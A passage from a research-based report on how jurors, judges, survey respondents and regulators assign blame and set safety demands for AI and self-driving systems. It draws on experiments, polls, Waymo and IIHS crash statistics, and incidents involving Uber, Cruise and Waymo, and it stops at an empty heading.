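Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three parties. Three participants had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript. Their second answers show the main ways of dealing with the AI's 15%.

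| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the whole 15% to the company. Participant B divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, by dividing 10, 40 and 35 by 0.85. Participant C cut the company's share and gave more to the author and the editor. If the author had lost $100,000 and the court deducted only her share of the fault, she would get $90,000 from A, $88,000 from B and $75,000 from C.

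Whether B's answer counts as shifting blame onto the victim and the user depends on who should take on the AI's share. If the company should absorb all of it, as in A's answer, blame shifted to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, as in B's, blame shifted in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two answers that gave the AI all of the fault and so left no other shares to scale up. Both percentages are the share of answers in which some blame shifted, not the amount of blame that shifted.

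American law has a precedent for each starting point. An employer normally bears an employee's fault as well as its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two to make 64%. But when a defendant is bankrupt, courts usually divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their own. In a California case, shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. An AI system that a company uses looks more like an employee than like an unrelated bankrupt defendant, which favors the higher figure. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to that view.

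Both figures are probably somewhat too high. Every participant received the correction about legal persons, and no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. The figures therefore include people who simply changed their minds about the victim, as well as those who were reassigning the AI's share.

None of the cases had a version in which a human assistant leaked the manuscript or deleted the data, so the experiment can't show whether people blame an AI more or less than a person. It does show who may bear the consequences when people blame an AI, and sometimes that is the person who was harmed.

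Rachlinski and Wistrich reminded the judges of the 50% cutoff, so some may have chosen a share of the fault that would get the injured woman paid. In the last stage of Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, some participants learned a rule with a cutoff and watched a calculator turn their percentages into dollars as they answered a third time. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had learned rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore his compensation, and called it "a small adjustment." Few people seem to adjust their answers this way, but the judges knew the rule before they answered, so they had no earlier figure to stick to.

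### Doctors who overrule an AI

In malpractice cases the defendant is usually a doctor, and the machine's role is to give advice. The experiments therefore test how jurors judge a person who followed or ignored that advice.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In a case about a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

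Bernstein thinks that many people believe AI "gets everything perfect." In support of this, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed. But the harsher verdict on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI doesn't have to reflect special faith in machines, because the AI's finding showed that the bleed was visible on the scan. A colleague's correct reading would have been equally damaging to the radiologist, but the study didn't test that case.

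Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% found a failure of care. When the radiologist looked both before and after seeing it, and missed the bleed both times, 53% did. Jurors apparently gave credit for the effort of forming an independent opinion.

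Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such verdicts give radiologists a reason to agree with an AI and order more tests, because disagreeing with it and being wrong is expensive. The extra tests make patients anxious, and everyone shares the cost.

Legal scholars had expected the opposite danger, that doctors would avoid useful AI advice because departing from standard care exposes them to lawsuits. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a doctor who consults the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian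 cancer and either accepts or rejects its advice. The treatment harms her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | U.S. adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Nonstandard | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
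| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | Standard | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor went against both the AI and normal practice, so the rating doesn't show which mattered. Comparing the two rows with a nonstandard dose is more informative, because the treatment and the harm are the same. Americans and German doctors found the decision more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but among the German public the difference was too small to detect.

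The AI's advice protected the doctor, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms. Such an aversion would lead people to condemn a doctor for letting software choose an unusual dose. Tacconelli and colleagues did not include a human specialist, so it is unknown whether a specialist's advice would have protected the doctor more.

High expectations of machines could explain both the medical results and the judges' treatment of the taxi. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people who expect a lot from a machine will blame a human who overrides it, and will also blame the machine when it fails alone. Bernstein's result with error rates fits this explanation, since lowering expectations of the AI helped the radiologist. The taxi cases fit less well, because the judges read that self-driving cars were no safer than human drivers and still gave them more of the fault. Perhaps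 the judges didn't believe that statement, or perhaps the gap would have been larger without it. Rachlinski and Wistrich didn't test a version that left it out.

### Real verdicts

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case in which a Tesla on Autopilot had hit an SUV and killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside it. The driver had bent down to pick up a dropped phone and believed the car would detect any obstacle. The jury assigned 67% of the liability to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Korean news outlet Bizhankook. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's motions contesting the verdict, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

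The jury's division of fault resembles the results of experiments on shared control, where people blame the human more when human and machine both fail. The jury assigned Tesla half as much fault as the driver, but Tesla has to pay the entire $200 million in punitive damages because these fall only on the party whose conduct warranted them. The percentages of fault alone therefore understate how severely the jury treated the company.

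The jury faulted Tesla partly for marketing that led buyers to think automated driving was safe. This is about as close as a real verdict comes to showing betrayal aversion, because the case involved a promise of safety, a driver who relied on it and a death. But juries can award punitive damages for misleading claims about any product, and a manufacturer that had exaggerated the power of its brakes might have paid just as much.

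No second jury heard the same case with an ordinary car, so the size of the one award doesn't show whether the jury treated the machine more harshly. A single award could fall anywhere in a wide range, as the judges' awards show. The judges all read the same description of the programmer's injuries, yet even among those who read about the self-driving taxi, a tenth awarded $10,000 or less and a tenth awarded $1 million or more. Which judge decided the case affected the award far more than whether a person or a computer was driving.

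The cases that reach a verdict are also unrepresentative. Changing Lanes points out that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has never lost a verdict like Tesla's, and credits the company's policy of accepting responsibility for how its cars drive. That may be right, but a company that accepts responsibility will also settle more claims, and settled claims don't reach a verdict. Waymo's taxis also have no driver for a jury to blame, so a trial would differ from Tesla's. Settlements from many similar crashes, with and without human drivers, would allow a fairer comparison, but companies and insurers rarely make them public.

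## Surveys of how safe people say machines must be

Unlike jurors, who judge a machine after it has hurt someone, passengers decide beforehand whether to ride. If they refuse, a technology can fail even if it never loses a lawsuit. In three studies, Shariff and colleagues asked Americans for the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride. Half of each sample answered about a human driver instead of a self-driving car, so comparing the two groups shows how much of the safety margin people demand is specific to machines.

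### What people ask of any driver

In the first study, 1,745 people answered on a slider that ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. Even fewer would accept a human driver at that level, though the difference could be due to chance. People were clearly less willing to accept the machine than the human driver only when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

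A better explanation for the 11% is that people compared the car's driving with their own. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and someone who believes that has little reason to get into a car that avoids 10%. The odds of accepting a self-driving car at the 75% mark were less than a quarter as high for people who rated their own safety above that mark. The same people answered both questions, so some of this link may come from a habit of dragging every slider to the right.

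The third study, with 1,925 people, used percentiles. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a machine to be safer than 79%. The typical driver is at the 50th percentile, so they wanted a human driver to be 18 points above typical and a machine to be 29 points above. On this scale, they wanted about three-fifths of the machine's margin from a human driver too.

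Half of the participants first read about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. They rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less of human drivers, by roughly 8 to 10 points, judging from the test statistics. Their demand on machines was only about 2 points lower, which is too little to distinguish from no difference. People seem to judge machines by a separate standard that doesn't depend much on how well they think they drive. If they set that standard by adding a margin to their own driving, both demands should have been lower.

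The second study, with 896 people, also suggests that the two parts of the margin are not additive. Among people who did not claim to be safer than 75% of drivers, the odds of accepting a driver at that level were about three times as high for a human as for a machine, but the odds were nearly the same among those who did. Very confident drivers apparently turn down other drivers at that level, whether human or machine. The first study doesn't show this pattern, so it may depend on the scale.

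The sliders push the answers up. The accident scale did not let anyone accept a car slightly worse than average, and a person who clicked at random would on average demand half as many accidents. The percentile scale ended at "Only if it were 100% safe," a tempting choice for anyone who just wants a very safe car. The question in the second study also switched from buying a self-driving car to riding in one. These problems affect the answers about humans and machines alike, so the 11-point gap is more trustworthy than the 79th percentile figure. The gap may still partly reflect the news, because the third study took place on May 22, 2018, two months after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

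### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

The most quoted safety margin comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), a survey of 499 people in China. Liu, Yang and Xu inferred how many times as safe a self-driving car should be from answers to a different question, rather than asking for the multiple directly.

Participants read the road death figures for China, the United States and the world. They then rated a series of risks, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. One group considered traffic with human drivers, and the other considered a future in which all daily transport is self-driving. Liu and colleagues counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a line for each group showing how acceptance falls as risk rises. The safety margin is the ratio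 between the risks at which the two lines reach the same level of acceptance.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. If x is the yearly risk of dying on the road, the share of Koreans who accept it is

- with human drivers: −0.121 ln x − 0.891
- with self-driving cars: −0.096 ln x − 0.752

The first line reaches 50% acceptance at about 10 deaths per million people per year and the second at about 2.2, so the ratio is 4.6. The ratio varies with the share of people who accept the risk. For 30% of Koreans to accept self-driving cars, the cars would have to be 3.0 times as safe as the human-driven cars that 30% accept. For 80%, the multiple is 8.7. The Chinese ratios run from 3.3 to 6.4, and the Chinese average for injuries instead of deaths is 2.4. "Four to five" is therefore a rounded summary of a range,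 and the right multiple depends on how many people a company or regulator wants to satisfy.

A much larger number also comes from these surveys. Franklin and colleagues, for example, cite the Chinese survey for the claim that people want automated vehicles to be "multiple orders of magnitude safer than human drivers." The table shows where that figure comes from.

| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
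|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Level that half of participants accept with human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Level that half of participants accept with self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues borrowed two terms from industrial safety. Their "tolerable" criterion compares the last two rows and requires cars to be four to five times as safe. Their "broadly acceptable" criterion compares the last row with actual road deaths. Using a worldwide figure of 174 deaths per million, Insurance Journal (2018) reports a gap of about 350 times, which Liu and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold improvement would make cars about as safe as trains and airliners.

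Most of the larger number has nothing to do with machines either. Half of the Chinese participants accepted only 2.1 deaths per million with people driving, and by that standard human drivers are about 90 times too dangerous. Their limit for self-driving cars was about four times stricter. These participants presumably still use the roads, so whether people call a risk "hard to accept" is a poor guide to whether they will put up with it.

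The smaller ratio comes from risks far below current ones, so Insurance Journal's translation of it into 75 to 80% fewer deaths than on current roads should be read with caution. On the Korean lines, about 24% of people accept today's 85 deaths per million with humans driving. The same share would accept self-driving cars at about 32 deaths per million, which is 2.7 times as safe. On the Chinese lines, the ratio is about 2.5. By this calculation, self-driving cars would need to cause about 60% fewer deaths to be as acceptable as current traffic. The estimate is approximate because it relies on the part of the lines where few people accept the risk.

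Liu told an interviewer, in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that the Chinese result came from a single survey and was not conclusive. In a direct check in the later Korean work, students rated from 1 to 10 their willingness to ride in either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving taxi with the average safety of human drivers. The ratings averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the self-driving taxi. Another 120 Koreans rated a self-driving taxi five times as safe, and their average of 5.6 was not detectably different from the 6.1 for the human driver. Nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe, so the experiment suggests that five times as safe is enough, but not that it is necessary.

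People felt more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi than about the human-driven one (5.4 against 3.5), even when the self-driving taxi was five times as safe. In both China and South Korea, lower trust explained why people found the risk of an equally safe machine less acceptable. Fear did not explain this, though it mattered more for whether they would get in. The role of trust is a difficulty for betrayal aversion, because people can feel betrayed only by something they have trusted. Distrust is a simpler explanation for why people want a large safety margin. A passenger who suspects that the company exaggerates its safety figures will want figures high enough that the car would still be safe if they were exaggerated.

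### Choosing between deaths

People in these surveys can ask for more safety without giving anything up. In the spring of 2018, Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (*Death by automation*, 2020) instead had people in The Hague and Delft choose between transport policies. Participants imagined the Netherlands in 2045, with half of all traffic automated. Each policy came with a yearly number of deaths caused by conventional cars, by technical failures of automated cars, and by people hacking or misusing automated cars. Each policy also cut travel time by up to 30%.

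The choices of 197 participants imply that a death from a technical failure counted 1.54 times as much as a death from a conventional car, and a death from deliberate misuse 2.22 times as much. To offset those weights, deaths would have to fall by 35% if technical failures caused all the remaining deaths, and by 55% if misuse did. Huang and colleagues conclude that halving road deaths would be enough for the Dutch public. That follows from the weights unless misuse causes more than about two-thirds of the remaining deaths. They also cite an earlier Dutch experiment by Overakker that found weights of about 4 and 5.5, so the same method can produce much larger weights.

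These weights are lower than the multiples from the riding surveys for three reasons. Participants were choosing for a country rather than for themselves, and Koehler and Gershoff found that people choosing for someone else were more willing to accept the safer product. Participants could also see the total number of deaths. Finally, they could gain shorter travel times, and a 10% cut made up for roughly 35 deaths a year from conventional cars, in a country with about 600. Someone who makes that trade will not insist on a fixed level of safety regardless of what else the ride offers, although a slider that covers only safety will record a fixed level.

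A randomly chosen second group saw an expert's forecast in which automated vehicles already caused between 130 and 230 deaths a year. Their weight for technical failures was 1.12, too close to 1 to count as a difference, and their weight for misuse fell to 1.71. This is the reference-level effect, and it suggests that the extra weight on technical failures depends mostly on how rare such deaths are now. The sample was small and had more men and more graduates than the Dutch population, but the comparison between the groups is fair.

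### An older explanation

Research on risk offers an explanation for the safety margin other than betrayal. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks society accepts from accident statistics. He estimated that people tolerate risks about a thousand times as great when they take them voluntarily as when others impose them. His method assumes that society has found a sensible balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so a new technology is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than an old one with similar benefits. By that reasoning, a self-driving car as safe as a human driver should be acceptable.

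Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that assumption and asked people directly. In their 1978 study and a later repeat, people's answers implied that ordinary motor vehicles should be five to eight times safer than they were, according to Liu and colleagues. That is at least as much as the famous multiple for self-driving cars, even though these cars had human drivers. The research also found that people accept less risk from a technology that seems new, outside their control or capable of causing a catastrophe. The first two descriptions fit self-driving cars.

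The account fits Huang's results well. Respondents gave more weight to deaths from hacking than to deaths from technical failure, although a technical failure is more clearly a broken promise by the maker. Passengers have very little control over whether a hacker takes over their car.

Control explains the results of Shariff and colleagues less well. A passenger in a human-driven taxi doesn't control the car either, yet people still asked for 11 points more from a machine. They may value being able to tell a driver to slow down, or the extra may come from unfamiliarity. Trends in the United States point toward control rather than unfamiliarity. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over those years while comfort with robotaxis and private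 self-driving cars fell. All of them became more familiar, but passengers don't expect to drive a train, so they lose no control when it is automated.

General unease about technology explains some of the variation between people, but less than one might expect. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analyzed a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans and found that those most worried about AI were also the most worried about speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads. But people's ratings of AI driving against human driving followed their trust in AI rather than their level of worry. Using the same survey, Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor*, report that concern about local drivers made almost no overall difference to that rating. This concern was linked to a slightly better opinion of AI driving but also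 to a worse opinion of AI in general, and the two nearly canceled out. These findings are correlational, but they agree with what Shariff and colleagues found when they lowered people's opinion of their own driving, which is that thinking less of human drivers does little to make people favor machines.

### People who have taken a ride

If people demand extra safety from driverless cars because the cars are unfamiliar, those who have ridden in one should demand less extra safety. Three American surveys compare riders with other people.

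In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 5% of adults said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026). Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, reported 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults that February and March. J.D. Power (2024) studied robotaxi users earlier.

| Survey | What it measured | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable with riding | 40% | 5% |
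| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable with riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| J.D. Power | Confidence in riding | 76% | 20% |

The gaps are large, but people who already like the technology are more likely to try it. Riders are disproportionately young, male, well paid and highly educated, and Batur and Pendyala find that all of these groups are more comfortable with the technology. Self-selection could even explain the whole Pew result. About 2% of adults have taken a ride and feel very comfortable, while almost 5% feel very comfortable but have not taken one. If riding changed nobody's mind, very comfortable people would have to have been about nine times as likely as everyone else to take a ride, which is a large but conceivable difference for a new service in a few cities.

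Some evidence suggests that exposure to automated cars makes people view them more favorably. J.D. Power found confidence of 34% among people who had not ridden in a robotaxi but lived in a city with them, compared with 20% in the general population without experience of one. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 52% of people in areas served by Waymo thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. However, companies may have chosen cities where people already viewed robotaxis more favorably. The field experiment in which people's trust rose after a ride in a semi-automated car is better evidence because it followed the same people.

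None of these surveys asked riders how much safer than a human driver the car should be. Comfort is a poor substitute for that question, since a rider may feel comfortable because the car seems to have met a high standard. The closest evidence on what people demand is that three-quarters of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong. Riders wanted this as much as non-riders did, but were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport. If riding caused that difference, it builds trust without reducing the wish for control, so it should shrink only the part of the extra safety margin that comes from unfamiliarity.

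Too few people have ridden in self-driving cars for their experience to affect national opinion much. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 78% of drivers were afraid to ride in one in early 2017. That share fell to 63% later that year and rose to 73% in April 2018, after the fatal Uber crash. By February 2025 it was about 60%, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025), and 13% of drivers would trust such a car, up from 9% a year earlier. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that public confidence is not keeping pace with awareness, while expectations for safety are rising.

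### Stated refusals and actual rides

Hypothetical questions can produce very one-sided answers. When YouGov asked 1,002 American adults in August 2025 to choose between two taxis with the same cost and convenience, 78% picked the one with a human driver and 9% the driverless one. Axios' *Poll* (2026) found a less one-sided split in Denver, where Waymo was preparing to start service. Among voters there who had not ridden in an autonomous taxi, 58% thought they were unlikely to and 32% thought they would. The Denver question is closer to a real decision, because people there will soon be able to order one. But the two questions also ask different things, since someone can prefer a human driver and still take whichever car comes first.

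People may also answer direct questions partly according to what they think others believe. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, asked people in several countries to give one to five stars to a driver who had hit some pedestrians to save others. Participants rated AI and human drivers about equally. But when the researchers asked directly whether such drivers should be allowed to make ethical decisions, participants were more negative about AI. Part of the difference disappeared when the researchers told them to set aside what society thinks. Participants in the German experiment, which used similar dilemmas, did rate machines more harshly, so indirect questions don't always remove the aversion. Still, when a poll asks people directly whether they would trust a driverless car, they may give what they believe is the respectable opinion.

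In a University of Southern California survey of Los Angeles County, reported by LAist, about 5% of residents had taken a driverless vehicle in the past year, compared with 28% who had used ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft. That is roughly one driverless user for every six ride-hailing users, a higher ratio than YouGov's nine to 78, even though robotaxis were newer and did not cover the whole county. These usage figures are hard to interpret because a person can belong to both groups and some of the rides were surely taken out of curiosity. Only 9% of residents felt safe using a robotaxi, but only 12% felt safe using a ride-hailing app with a human driver, less than half the share who had used one.

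## Reactions to accidents involving deployed systems

### The safety record so far

Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered enough miles that their record can be compared with the safety margins people ask for in surveys. Waymo itself publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had roughly 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the about 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

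Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo takes its crash counts from those reports. The figures for human drivers come from state police records and official mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

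Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo and the companies write the crash reports.

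The first four rows of the table come from Waymo. The last row gives the rates from the IIHS study, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Fewer crashes | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 10 |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 2.9 |
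| Serious injury or death, all areas | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 19 |
| Worth reporting to police, four cities | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 3.2 |

Waymo reaches the "four to five times as safe" level from the Chinese and Korean surveys for injury crashes overall, but not for injury crashes in Los Angeles or for police-reportable crashes. Some experts ask for more. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

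The two studies differ more in some individual cities. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', though from a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies count different crashes and use different human benchmarks. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same crowded neighborhoods, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is fairer to its cars because suburban driving is easier.

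The Waymo was also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crashes from several companies. About 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with somebody inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The safety gain is therefore real, but passengers should expect a somewhat smaller one than the injury figure suggests, because that figure includes empty cars.

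The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, so it may have missed a few.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles to show a statistically significant difference. Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths in 271 million miles. Cars exactly as deadly as the average human driver would still have about a one in five chance of causing no more than one death over that distance.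 The estimate of three is approximate because national figures include rural roads and freeways, but no plausible correction would make the sample large enough. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries, but only indirect evidence that they prevent deaths.

### A death in Arizona

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognized her as a pedestrian. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

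Arizona suspended Uber's testing. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A driver who killed someone in an ordinary car while looking at a phone could have received a similar punishment, so hers is not evidence of extra severity toward machines. It is consistent with the experiments on shared control.

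Arizona's treatment of Uber is harder to compare with how states treat other companies. When a delivery driver kills someone while using a phone, the state doesn't usually order the rest of the company's vans off the road. But Uber's operator was part of an experimental safety system, and the NTSB found weaknesses in how the company ran it. Those weaknesses could have led to another death, which gave Arizona a reason to stop the tests even if nobody had felt betrayed.

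Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a later one involving Cruise were "sufficient" to reduce public confidence and shut down the programs. That claim is too strong for Uber, which resumed limited testing at the end of 2018 and sold its self-driving division two years later, when it was also trying to cut its losses.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits. The California State Assembly describes Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to deploy cars and its permit to test them without a human operator.

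A person driving behind the first car would probably have faced no charge for the initial impact, since nobody can avoid a woman thrown into their path without warning. Most people would then have got out to look instead of moving off again with her under the car, and anyone who knew she was there and drove on could have been prosecuted. The suspension was therefore a response to both a serious injury and a mistake that few human drivers would make.

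Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the agency later imposed a consent order on the company for failing to report the crash fully. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A human driver who left such a detail out of a police statement would also be in trouble. Because the case involved an injury, the dragging and concealment, the suspension can't show how California would have treated an equally bad crash that a company had reported honestly.

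Cruise lost its permits after one crash, which was an exceptional response. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that were possibly serious enough to report to the police. Most of the other crashes drew much less attention, so anyone who studies public reactions by starting from famous cases will miss them.

### Waymo's recalls and a child in a school zone

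A Waymo crash makes a useful comparison with Cruise's. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash promptly. The company said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, according to its computer model.

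The NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car injured a child outside a school. It almost never does so when a person driving an ordinary car causes a minor injury. The machine therefore received more scrutiny for a similar harm, though investigators can reasonably take more interest in software that will encounter many more children outside schools. California let the service continue. Prompt reporting may have helped Waymo, but the child's injuries were also far less serious than those of the woman Cruise's taxi dragged.

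Waymo's recalls show a different kind of response. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because they risked hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it announced another recall after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Such a recall is mostly a software update that corrects the whole fleet, whereas a person who illegally passes a school bus usually gets a fine, which does nothing to correct other drivers. A recall can be a lighter burden for the company than a traffic ticket is for a driver, though the word may sound harsher.

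Machines have sometimes escaped penalties that a human would have received. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to cite. The title of ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) indicates that this has since changed. Under the old rules, a company faced too little enforcement for small offenses but could face a very large penalty for a serious one. Looking only at the large penalties would make officials seem more consistently harsh on machines than they were.

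### The freeway ban of November 2026

California's latest restriction on Waymo followed incidents in which nobody is known to have been harmed. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety."

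Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Strictly, that statement doesn't cover the car that met the patrol vehicles, but the Associated Press mentions no collision there either. The company then voluntarily paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

The DMV had reasons for the ban that don't depend on disliking machines. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had made similar incursions on May 18. The company then halted freeway rides across the country, updated its software, and resumed the rides in late July. A regulator who has accepted one fix and then sees the same fault again has good reason to be stricter. Road workers on foot have little protection from a car that ignores a closure, so waiting for an injury would have been a poor way to judge whether the danger was real.

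Interference with the police may have added to the reaction. A video of the car and the patrol vehicles spread widely on social media in the days around the decision. But the DMV mainly cited construction zones when it explained the hazard, and neither report shows that the video changed the outcome.

A human who drove into a construction closure might get a ticket, and one who tried to pass patrol cars during a traffic break could expect a harsher penalty, but nobody would ban other drivers from the freeway. Every Waymo runs the same software, so the fleet is more like a single driver who commits an offense in May, takes a course and does it again in November. Restricting that person's license would not seem extreme. California also let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, which suggests that officials were responding to a particular failure and had not lost faith in the cars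 altogether.

The comparison behind Waymo's 82% reduction leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether the ban was too harsh. Even a perfect freeway crash record might not have prevented the ban. Regulators evidently will not accept some behavior, however rarely it injures anyone, so a company that looks only at its average crash rate will miss part of the de facto safety target.

### An AI agent in a government portal

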